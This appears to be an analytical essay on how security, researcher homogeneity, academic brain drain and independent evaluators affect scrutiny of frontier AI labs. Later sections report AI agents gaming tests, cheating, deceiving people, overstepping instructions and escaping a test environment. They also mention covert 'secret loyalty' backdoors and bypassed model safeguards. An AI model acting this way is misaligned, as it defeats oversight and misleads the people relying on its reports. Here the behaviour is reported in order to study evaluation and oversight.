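The simplest way to reduce the risk from staff is to give fewer of them access to secrets. In the invented example, a lab of 1,000 people has a 65.1% chance of a breach if all of them can reach everything. If only 100 can, and the other 900 have nothing worth stealing, the chance falls to 14.0%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this kind of compartmentalisation the central principle of their framework. At the framework's higher levels, fewer and fewer people have complete knowledge of how a model works.

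But those people are also the ones who could notice that something is wrong. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each person with full access has a 1% chance of spotting a particular dangerous fault and reporting it, independently of the others:

| People with full access | Chance of a breach | Chance that someone reports the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 29.6% | 95.1% |
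| 100 | 14.0% | 63.4% |
| 30 | 7.8% | 26.0% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 300 more than halves the chance of a breach and reduces scrutiny only slightly. Going from 100 to 30 lowers the chance of a breach by only about six more points, but lowers the chance of catching the fault by 37. The exact figures are only illustrative, but wherever many people are looking for the same problem, the first restrictions on access are likely to prevent more breaches and lose less scrutiny than the last ones. If colleagues tend to miss the same things, 300 people may catch far fewer faults than this calculation suggests.

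Concentration makes the loss of scrutiny more serious. When several labs work at the frontier, experts at one can often recognise a problem in another's models, even if the second lab is secretive. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project would leave fewer people with both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. They worry in particular about secret loyalties, where an insider trains a model to covertly serve a particular person's interests. Strict compartments could help the insider, because colleagues who see only their own part of the work are less likely to notice the change.

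Tight security can also make pacing agreements between labs easier to break, because measures that hide a lab's progress from spies may hide it from rivals as well.

Much of this conflict is avoidable for weights. RAND notes that most people who use a model's weights don't need to read all of them freely, so a lab can let staff work through interfaces that resist copying. A researcher or an outside tester could then run thousands of experiments on a model without being able to copy its weights. Some work, such as looking for hidden behaviour in a model's internal calculations, needs deeper access, but a lab can provide that on machines it controls and record who does what.

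Know-how is harder to protect in this way, because the people who check a training method have to understand it and can then take that knowledge with them. A lab could respond by choosing its reviewers carefully instead of having almost none. A small group from outside the project, with full access and a duty to report problems, would add little to the breach risk. In the example of a lab where 100 people have access, ten more at 0.1% each would raise the risk from 14.0% to 14.9%. These reviewers might also be more likely than the lab's own staff to find faults, such as the gaps that embedded evaluators found in OpenAI's monitoring.

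## Whether researchers in a few labs come to think alike

Extra reviewers are most useful when they notice different things. People who trained at the same universities, use the same methods and work for the same few companies may make many of the same mistakes. There is fair evidence that AI research has stopped becoming more varied, and that companies' research covers a narrower range of topics than other AI research. The evidence that frontier researchers share blind spots about safety is much weaker.

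### How shared mistakes defeat extra reviewers

Suppose five reviewers examine a model, and each has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Now suppose they share a single judgement half the time, perhaps because they all rely on the same test, and otherwise judge independently. The chance that all five miss the flaw is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0.24%, or about 15%.

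| Reviewers | Chance that all miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| Five, independent | 0.24% |
| Five who share a judgement half the time | 15.1% |
| Ten who share a judgement half the time | 15.0% |
| Five who share a judgement half the time, but each miss only 20% of flaws | 10.0% |
| Five who share a judgement half the time, plus one independent outsider who misses 60% | 9.1% |

Doubling the number of similar reviewers barely helps. Adding one fairly poor outside reviewer helps more than cutting every insider's error rate by a third. The degree of overlap in this example is invented, but the same reasoning applies to labs. A second lab is a useful check on the first only to the extent that its staff make different mistakes.

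### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for the answer in 1.84 million papers that researchers had posted to a preprint archive by August 2020. They picked out the papers on AI and used a statistical model to sort the words in their abstracts into several hundred topics. They then measured diversity in three ways:

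- Balance is higher when papers spread more evenly across topics.
- The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each one has.
- The Rao-Stirling measure combines these ideas. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them. Two topics at a distance of 1 score 0.25 if each has half the papers, but only 0.09 if one has 90%.

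Balance and the Rao-Stirling measure rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning (training large neural networks on large datasets) spread into new areas. Both levelled off from 2017, and the Weitzman measure did so earlier. These patterns broadly held when Klinger and colleagues changed the topic model and how they selected papers. Diversity had therefore stopped growing and perhaps begun to fall, which is a weaker finding than the paper's title suggests.

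Papers with a company author were less diverse than the rest on every measure. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each had published. Companies' research was less diverse in 15 of 18 versions of this analysis, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five. Companies did more work on language, vision and computing hardware, and less on health, ethics and alternatives to deep learning. Their papers received about twice as many citations as other papers, so their choices may influence what other researchers study.

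Since then the field has shifted toward language models. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword, under 4% of the 2022 total. In 2025, 3,720 papers had one, about 19% of that year's total. Other subjects lost share, but the conferences grew so quickly that the number of papers without such a keyword also nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025.

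*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that computer science papers have become more similar in topic, while physics and mathematics papers have not. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) describes a trend in AI topics that fits the earlier narrowing. But safety is one of the subjects that have grown, according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers.

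Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, asked whether academics are adopting companies' habits as well as their topics. The study used 9,253 papers with published code, about 80% of them by purely academic teams. These teams covered a wider range of topics than companies did and kept their own habits, such as formally publishing more of their papers. Mixed teams were more like companies, and papers with even one company author tended to have less varied topics and more conventional combinations of them.

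Convergence therefore seems to happen mainly through joint projects, although companies may instead be choosing partners who already share their interests. Joint work may also have benefits, since *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier research that found papers written jointly by companies and universities were more likely to be novel.

All these studies measure what people write about, which is a poor guide to their judgement. Two researchers who both study language models can disagree completely about how dangerous the models are. The studies also miss whatever the labs keep secret.

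### Where the similarity could come from

Researchers may already be alike when a lab hires them. In Klinger and colleagues' data, the organisations with the narrowest research included Google, Microsoft, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Berkeley. The four universities were also among companies' most frequent co-authors. A lab that recruits mainly from them may get people with similar training. However, the estimates for individual universities are very uncertain, and they measure how varied the research topics are, not how similar the graduates are.

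Once one method leads, it becomes harder to replace because it has the best hardware, software and supply of skilled colleagues, while anyone who keeps an alternative alive takes on a burden for a benefit that everyone shares. Labs also compare their models on the same standard tests, called benchmarks, so they can all overlook whatever a benchmark leaves out. Similar technology is also dangerous in Choi and colleagues' model because it makes early release more tempting.

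Shared social circles are harder to observe, but citations partly show whose work researchers read. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten conferences between 1998 and 2022, identifying industry funding from the acknowledgements. They call industry-funded research increasingly insular, but they put its extra citations to other industry-funded work at only 2%. It also cited recent papers more and old ones less. This is slight evidence of a closed circle, and the data predate the current labs' dominance.

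Staff who change labs take their methods and assumptions with them, and academics who join companies tend to do less novel work afterwards. But a newcomer can question habits that colleagues no longer notice. Frequent moves may therefore make each lab less uniform but the labs more alike.

Pay could push researchers' judgement in the same direction. Many frontier researchers hold shares in their employer, and a delayed release could make those shares less valuable. Each reviewer then has a similar reason to read a doubtful test result as a pass. This is an inference from incentives rather than a measured effect. Shareholding also gives reviewers a reason for caution, because a serious accident could make the shares worthless.

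### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Biomedical research provides better evidence of how an elite affects its field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared 3,076 small research fields that had lost one of these scientists with 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientists had survived. The two groups of fields had followed similar paths until the deaths, so the deaths probably caused the later differences.

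After a star scientist died, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the field's total output rose by about 5%, though this increase could be due to chance. The growth came from people in other fields, who drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers.

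Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of money or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader. The researchers also found weaker evidence that surviving collaborators could still limit entry where they formed a close-knit group or controlled access to funding and publication.

An elite can therefore hold back good ideas without trying to. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields structured differently, such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do most of the work. Frontier AI is closer to particle physics in this respect. If a leading AI researcher retired, outsiders with a new way to train large models would still need the chips to try it.

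### Do varied groups beat expert groups?

A well-known simulation seems to show that variety can matter more than skill. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, had simple computer programs search for high values on a ring of points, each assigned a random value. Each program has a few step sizes, such as 4, 5 and 12. It checks the point that many places ahead, moves there if the value is higher, and stops when none of its steps finds an improvement. In a group, each program starts where the previous one stopped.

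In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with 2,000 points and values from 1 to 100. A group of nine programs chosen at random reached an average of 94.8, while a group of the nine best individual programs reached 92.5. The random group scored higher in 97.6% of runs. The best programs got stuck in the same places because they used nearly the same steps. On one ring, all nine used steps of both 4 and 12.

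Critics have reproduced this result but dispute its meaning. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that the theorem Hong and Page offered alongside the simulation was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The corrected theorem amounts to the claim that a group with every kind of program beats many copies of the best one. Thompson also built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and these did worse than a typical random group. Thompson concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects most of these criticisms but agrees that randomness matters.

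Grim and colleagues raise an objection more relevant to hiring experts. On a random ring, the best programs are lucky, because their steps work no better than others on the next ring. When the researchers gave neighbouring points similar values, success on one ring better predicted success on another, and the best programs beat random groups. Random groups won again when the programs could draw on a wider range of steps. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability.

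The simulation therefore gives a lab no reason to prefer varied recruits to expert ones. The kind of task may be a better guide. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites research in which ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems and diversity more for estimating an uncertain quantity. Designing a training run is a technical problem, while judging the chance of a disaster is closer to an estimate, so variety may be more valuable among the people who assess models than among those who build them.

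It may also matter whether people differ within groups or between them. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) describes a simulation in which mixing people of different abilities always worked best. Grouping people with similar knowledge worked better in the long run, because it preserved differences between the groups. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* also cites studies in which groups solved complex tasks better with fewer links between members. These results favour several labs with distinct ways of thinking over one merged lab, but constant movement of staff between labs would erode that advantage.

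### How warning signs come to seem normal

People can also notice a problem and gradually stop treating it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then, those who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe, and managers overruled them.

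A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each launch had a 5% chance of disaster, ten launches in a row would still succeed about 60% of the time.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to AI labs. They identify four mechanisms:

- Pressure to deliver makes safety checks look like obstacles.
- People take past success as proof of safety.
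- The division of work keeps warnings from those who could act on them.
- Overseers grow too close to the organisations they oversee.

Besides *Challenger*, the paper examines the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Operators at Three Mile Island had become used to improvising around small faults without reporting them. Boeing's own employees carried out much of the safety analysis that its regulator was supposed to oversee.

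The evidence for these mechanisms outside AI is good. Official investigations documented all three disasters, and a review of 33 studies found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But cases that ended in disaster can show only how the process works, not how often it ends that way.

Barkett and colleagues point to facts about AI labs that fit the pattern of normalization of deviance. Safety researchers have publicly resigned over their employers' priorities, labs write and enforce their own safety policies, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. The argument is an analogy, and they acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", that labs learning from experience could leave a similar record, and that people in AI safety are much more aware of such risks than NASA was.

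They also suggest that revising a safety policy in response to new safety information is a sign that a lab is learning, while loosening it in response to competition is a sign of drift. The record so far is mixed. Some of the labs' weakened promises to pause now depend on what competitors do, but OpenAI shelved a model that fell short in its alignment tests.

In all three historical cases, someone inside raised concerns through the proper channels and was overruled. Hiring people who think differently would not have been enough, because the sceptics also needed the power to stop a launch, a reactor or an aircraft.

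### What similarity is good for

The unwritten know-how behind frontier models spreads fastest among people who work closely together. An engineer who has watched a training run fail can warn colleagues the same day, while an outsider might need months to learn what an unusual result looks like. Some of the shared background that leads researchers to make the same mistakes also helps them recognise a fault quickly.

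Frontier labs also disagree in public about methods and risk. Anthropic's chief executive wants slower development, while Mistral's leaders play down the dangers. Some companies release their models' weights and others keep them private. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they found different weaknesses in each lab's models. Two labs with closely connected staff had made different mistakes, though both sets of tests could have missed the same flaws.

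Safety requires some uniformity too, because outsiders can't compare labs that all measure different things. Suppose three labs' models have the same flaw. A common test misses it 30% of the time, while tests the labs design themselves each miss it 50% of the time, independently. Any one lab is then more likely to find the flaw with the common test. But all three labs miss it 30% of the time with the common test and only 12.5% of the time with their own. The separate tests are better if a lab that finds the flaw warns the others, as members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to do. If each lab ran both the common test and its own, all three would miss the flaw less than 4% of the time.

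## How the move from universities to companies affects independent expertise

If every lab misses a flaw, only someone outside the labs can find it. Many of the people able to do so have traditionally worked at universities, but companies have been hiring them away for more than a decade. American universities still have about three times as many AI researchers as they had around 2000, but the number at companies has grown faster, and the researchers companies attract are often young and highly cited. This shift plausibly makes AI less safe, but nobody has measured the effect directly.

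### Where AI researchers work

Early evidence of the shift came from companies' share of the biggest AI models, which Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in 2023 had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*. The best data on people come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021 by linking academic papers to confidential Census Bureau records of their writers' jobs and pay. It counted people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI or a closely related field than in any other. Earlier studies relied on publications alone and lost track of people who stopped publishing, whereas the job records still cover them.

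In 2001, 48% of these researchers worked in industry, and by 2019 the share was 68%. The numbers behind the percentages look less alarming for universities:

| Period | Researchers in industry | Researchers in universities | Industry researchers per academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2000 | 3,500 | 3,800 | 0.9 |
| Around 2005 | 6,900 | 6,000 | 1.2 |
| Around 2010 | 12,000 | 8,200 | 1.5 |
| Around 2015 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 1.8 |
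| Around 2020 | 22,500 | 12,000 | 1.9 |

Universities did not run out of AI researchers. Each academic simply has about twice as many industry researchers to keep up with.

"Industry" in this study means every employer outside higher education, including hospitals, banks and nonprofits. A scientist who left a university for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would be counted as moving to industry but would still be an independent expert. The university figures also include some doctoral students. The study therefore measures the decline in universities' share well, but gives only a rough idea of how many people can assess a frontier model independently.

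The pay gap between industry and universities has widened, especially among the best-paid researchers. The threshold for the top 1% of AI researchers by pay rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The industry figure excludes unexercised share options, so the real gap is probably wider. The gap has also grown since 2021. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

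Some researchers accept lower pay for academic freedom. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved to industry later earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities, which puts academic pay about 39% lower. The freedom to publish might make up for half of that difference. It would make up for a much smaller share at the top of the pay scale, where academic pay is 80% lower.

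### What has happened since 2021

The census data end the year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and newer figures are mixed. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes all of the growth to people who took academic jobs. It also describes industry's share as flat, which is hard to reconcile with that claim, but under either claim the share of new AI PhDs going into industry had stopped rising by 2024.

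Surveys of computing as a whole look worse for universities. The Computing Research Association found in 2025 that more than 60% of new American PhDs whose jobs were known went into industry, which was still the most common destination. The number of computer science doctorates reached a record, but new enrolments fell by 15% in a year. These figures include many people who do not work on AI, so they do not contradict the AI Index.

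Companies' share of papers at five large AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). This could mean that academics are doing a larger share of the research or that companies are publishing less of their work. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that large technology companies may be moving to their own publishing channels. The share of industry-funded papers at leading venues has fallen by 14% since 2020, but other researchers engage with those papers more than before.

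### Who leaves

Young researchers are much more likely than older ones to leave universities for industry. In the census data, 6.6% of AI academics under 40 moved to industry in 2021, up from 4.4% in 2010, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over. About 70% of those who leave are still in industry five years later. After 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer design, the rise in young researchers' departures came entirely from moves to firms at least 20 years old with 1,000 or more employees. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to be in that group, so the data describe moves to large technology companies better than moves to today's leading labs.

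Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. Their model, which Schneier and Sanders summarise, draws on nearly seven million papers. In it, a researcher who is about five years into a career and among the most cited is 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than a ten-year veteran with an average number of citations. That figure compares two very different people and doesn't describe academics in general, but it suggests that universities are losing many of those who would have led research groups for decades.

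Companies appear to use publications to find these people. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tested this with submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its referees' ratings. Many papers get middling ratings, and their acceptance depends heavily on which editor handles them. The study compared authors whose papers were accepted with otherwise similar authors whose similarly rated papers were not.

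Having a paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Among students, only men became more likely to move to these companies; women became more likely to get a permanent-track university job. Open publication lets outsiders check one another's work, but it also helps companies identify researchers to hire.

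### What they stop publishing

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved from one university to another. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year and receiving 530% more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large partly because academics seldom receive them. Before moving, the researchers who went to industry averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year, so the estimates amount to roughly 1.4 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents a year.

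The two groups' output had followed similar trends before one group moved to companies, which makes it more likely that the new job caused the change. But those who stayed in universities had been publishing more, at 3.39 papers a year, so companies may attract people who already care less about publishing.

Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall in a separate set of 150,000 computer scientists. Five years after joining one of the six large companies, researchers published 46% fewer AI papers than those who had taken permanent-track university posts. They roughly estimate that about 1,050 fewer AI papers are published each year as a result. They caution that the true number could be lower, because researchers may publish more than usual while hoping for a job offer, or higher, because the most productive might have kept improving. Five leading AI conferences alone now publish nearly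 20,000 papers a year, so the number lost is modest, though it may include work by some of the field's best people.

The evidence on research quality is conflicting. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they leave universities. An earlier version of the study, from 2021, which Miserocchi and colleagues cite, found only a temporary rise in citations for researchers who moved. But Miserocchi and colleagues found that those who joined large companies produced a larger number of highly cited AI papers, though fewer in other areas of computer science. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a finding by Liang and colleagues that papers by company teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited.

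The disagreement may come partly from comparing different things, since a company's papers can be influential on average even if a particular scientist did more original work before joining. Neither influence nor originality is quite the right measure for safety, because a paper that repeats a lab's test and gets a different answer may be neither novel nor widely cited.

### What outsiders find

None of these studies measures safety. Fewer academics would make AI less safe only if academics had been doing work that protects the public and nobody else took it over. Schneier and Sanders argue that the outflow threatens universities' role in providing "independent critique and ethical scrutiny". Akcigit and colleagues say that universities are well placed to do long-term research on robustness and alignment, which companies may neglect. Neither source shows how much of this work academics actually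 do.

Recent cases show that outsiders find problems that a lab has missed, left open or not published. FAR.AI showed that an attacker with few resources could get past the safeguards on xAI's and Google's models. SaferAI's researchers pointed out that xAI had not shared the Grok 4 test results it had promised, and embedded evaluators found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

In each case the public learned something the company had not told it, though it is hard to know what the companies would have found on their own. Google and xAI may have known that their safeguards were weak, and OpenAI had given the evaluators access to look for gaps.

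People at nonprofits, not universities, made all three discoveries, which weakens the argument that safety depends on academics in particular. A nonprofit evaluator can specialise in tests that would do little for an academic career, and can hire people who have worked at a lab and know where to look. If enough academics leave universities for such organisations, outside scrutiny could improve even as the census data show a brain drain.

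Outsiders can also challenge a lab's decisions. Konwinski describes a 2026 Anthropic policy that could degrade a model's answers, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be using the model to train a competing system. Many researchers objected to this secrecy, and Anthropic reversed the policy. The objection concerned safety as well as fairness, because a researcher who unknowingly received degraded answers could have drawn false conclusions about the model. But the critics were disputing a deliberate choice, not finding a fault that Anthropic had overlooked.

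Konwinski concludes more broadly from the case that safety is "error correction". He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants more of the best researchers to be able to work at the frontier without joining a closed lab. He also has a commercial interest. He co-founded Databricks, a data and AI company, and Perplexity, an AI search company, which could both gain from wider access to frontier technology.

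His interests don't make the argument wrong, but the comparison with aviation is incomplete. Crash investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders, and regulators can ground an aircraft. Having more researchers work in the open would provide neither that evidence nor that authority. AI labs also have secrets that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so complete openness could create some of the risks it is supposed to reveal.

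### Whether outsiders can check a lab's claims

Scientists correct many errors by repeating other people's work. Outsiders can check claims about a released model's behaviour this way, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests, but they can seldom check claims about how a lab trained it. According to United Nations University, several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now come without details of their training code, size, data or training time.

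*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* reports that company papers still appearing at the five conferences document their code and data better than before, which makes them easier to reproduce. As an explanation, it suggests that the work companies still submit may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds, and that companies may share materials that no longer give them a competitive edge. If so, outsiders would be able to reproduce the work that matters least to frontier AI development.

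More academics could not repeat a lab's experiment without its details, and even with the details they may still lack the chips. But when a lab does publish its methods, as some do for their safety research, replication needs people who have time to do it and little to gain from agreeing with the lab. Such people are easier to find in a university than in a rival company.

### Who trains the next generation

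The loss of teachers may matter more in the long run than the loss of papers, because labs, nonprofits and governments all hire people whom universities have trained. The best evidence comes from start-ups. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities wholly or partly between 2004 and 2018, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 to found start-ups. They also studied 504 graduates who had founded AI companies.

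When more tenured AI professors left a university four to six years before a class graduated, fewer students in that class founded AI companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures, a typical difference between cases, was associated with nearly 5% fewer founders and 20% less early funding for the companies they did start. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin think this is because students already enrolled had time to learn from the professors before they left.

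Other results support that explanation. The effect was stronger when the departing professors worked on deep learning, and start-ups in other areas of information technology did not suffer. Gofman and Jin also found no sign that the affected universities attracted weaker doctoral students, at least as measured by the number who won prestigious fellowships. The students were apparently as good as before but learned less about AI.

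Start-ups are an awkward measure of the effect on safety, because fewer new AI companies could be an advantage if more rivals raise the risk of a race. The finding that a department can't easily replace what a leading professor teaches is more useful. Future evaluators and government advisers need much the same technical knowledge as founders, so professors' departures probably reduce the supply of all three, although nobody has tested this.

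No single company has a strong reason to hold back from hiring professors. The company that hires a professor gets all of that person's work, while every employer has fewer trained graduates to hire. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called this a tragedy of the commons in Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018).

Moves to industry now account for only a small part of universities' faculty losses, at least across computing as a whole. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, which reports on 2025, they made up 7.5% of reported losses, compared with 39% for retirements and 38% for moves to other universities. Recruitment is a bigger problem. Of 98 departments with an unfilled post, 46% said the main reason was that candidates had turned down their offers, though some of those candidates may have gone to other universities.

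The universities that the association tracks over time lost tenure-track faculty at every rank, including 6.6% of assistant professors, according to its *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Departments expect to expand their hiring of assistant professors by about 11.5% next year, which could make up for the loss if candidates accept. But the fall in doctoral admissions will mean fewer new PhDs in the early 2030s, so a shortage of outside experts could worsen then even if companies stopped hiring professors now.

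### Who advises governments

Governments need advisers who understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies that make them. Working at a university does not guarantee that independence. The share of AI academics with a second job outside universities rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, according to Akcigit and colleagues. These figures are probably too low because the records leave out most consulting. Academics who consult may still give honest advice, and it may be better informed than their colleagues' advice, but counting all academics as fully independent overstates the number who are.

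There is little direct evidence that governments have received worse advice because researchers moved to companies. A government can hire from industry, and former lab staff may know more about current models than professors do. But officials who expect to return to a lab have a reason not to offend it.

### Are people the real shortage?

Lack of money and computing power may limit independent research more than lack of people. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the American government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions. Universities could not afford that even if every researcher who had left for a lab returned.

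Access to computing power also helps explain why researchers leave universities. Moves to large, established firms sped up after the transformer made large computers and datasets more valuable, and Akcigit and colleagues see the cost of equipment as one reason universities have fallen behind. Raising academic salaries alone would not solve that problem. Public computing for researchers might keep some of them in universities and make those who stay more useful.

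Whether more people or more access would help most depends on the kind of problem. Suppose there are 100 outside experts, and each one with the necessary access has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. These invented figures give the chance that at least one expert finds it:

| Experts with access | No change | Twice as many experts, same share with access | Access for all 100 |
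|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 18% | 33% | 63% |
| 90 of 100 | 60% | 84% | 63% |

When few experts have access to a system, giving access to the rest helps more than doubling the number of experts, but when nearly all have it, adding experts helps more. Nearly all experts can test a released chatbot, since anyone can buy access to the model. Few outside experts, if any, can study faults in a lab's internal agents or training methods. Open-weight models allow some deeper work without a lab's permission, because researchers can examine the weights of a model only a few months behind the frontier.

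There is still a shortage of skilled people, most of whom are trained at universities. An evaluator such as METR, which has more trouble finding recruits than money, benefits less from access and funding if it lacks the people to use them.

### Safety research inside the labs

Labs employ many safety researchers, and the fall in publications after a move is a poor measure of how much safety work they do. A scientist who joins a lab to study deception in its models may publish less but learn more, because she can examine unreleased models and watch training as it happens. If she finds a fault before release, the lab can fix it without waiting for an outsider to notice. Labs also publish some of this work, including joint papers by researchers from rival labs and Anthropic's report on its own models' unintended actions.

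Moving a safety researcher from a university to a lab could help find errors if the lab gives her access and time and listens to her findings. Not every lab can be assumed to do this; xAI, for example, appears to have no meaningful safety team. The effect also depends on what she would have studied otherwise. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that corporate dominance has already affected which questions safety researchers investigate, and a lab has little reason to fund work that might show its whole approach is mistaken.

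Companies are harder to hold accountable when researchers leave universities to work for them. An academic who finds a fault can publish it over the company's objections, while an employee usually needs the company's approval and may own shares that would lose value if the fault became known. Even if the employee is twice as likely to find the fault, the public and rival labs may learn of it only when the company chooses to tell them.

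## What independent evaluators can check and what they depend on

An independent evaluator can publish findings that a lab's own employee could not, but needs the lab's permission to examine anything that isn't already public. Labs granted much more access in 2026. Six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, now work inside Anthropic, and four organisations have agreed to work inside OpenAI. Such access has already revealed facts that the companies had not made public. But the labs still decide which outsiders to admit and what they may see, and they can keep much of the evidence behind a finding secret.

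### How an outside evaluation works

Independent evaluators depend on labs for access to their models. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but across the industry testers often got only the final version, shortly before release. METR had limited time with OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, but still noticed that the model tended to manipulate tests in its favour.

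Even a long test of a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can do serious harm while the lab uses it internally, often long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the controls around a model, which testers can't judge from the model alone. Apollo adds that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the deeper testing itself, but the attack is good evidence for it.

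Testing depends more on skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When METR assessed four labs' internal models early in 2026, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Some apparently successful runs involved cheating, so a tester who only counted successes would have overestimated those agents. Someone has to read what the agents did, which takes permission as well as time, because the clearest evidence may be in a model's unedited reasoning, which ordinary users of the leading models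 usually can't see.

Evaluators then have to interpret the results, and often the lab's own argument about them. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. For this review, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR found that the report did not support its conclusion about catastrophic risk from models that automate research, and updated its review after Anthropic prepared changes to the report (METR, 2026). Finding the weak points in the argument took expertise, but METR also needed Anthropic's documents and answers to compare the argument with the facts.

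What an evaluator can publish depends on the terms it has negotiated. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had the right to approve the final text. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements but acknowledges its limits. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing before it approved the use of its private information. METR objected only to the redactions that mattered most. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies.

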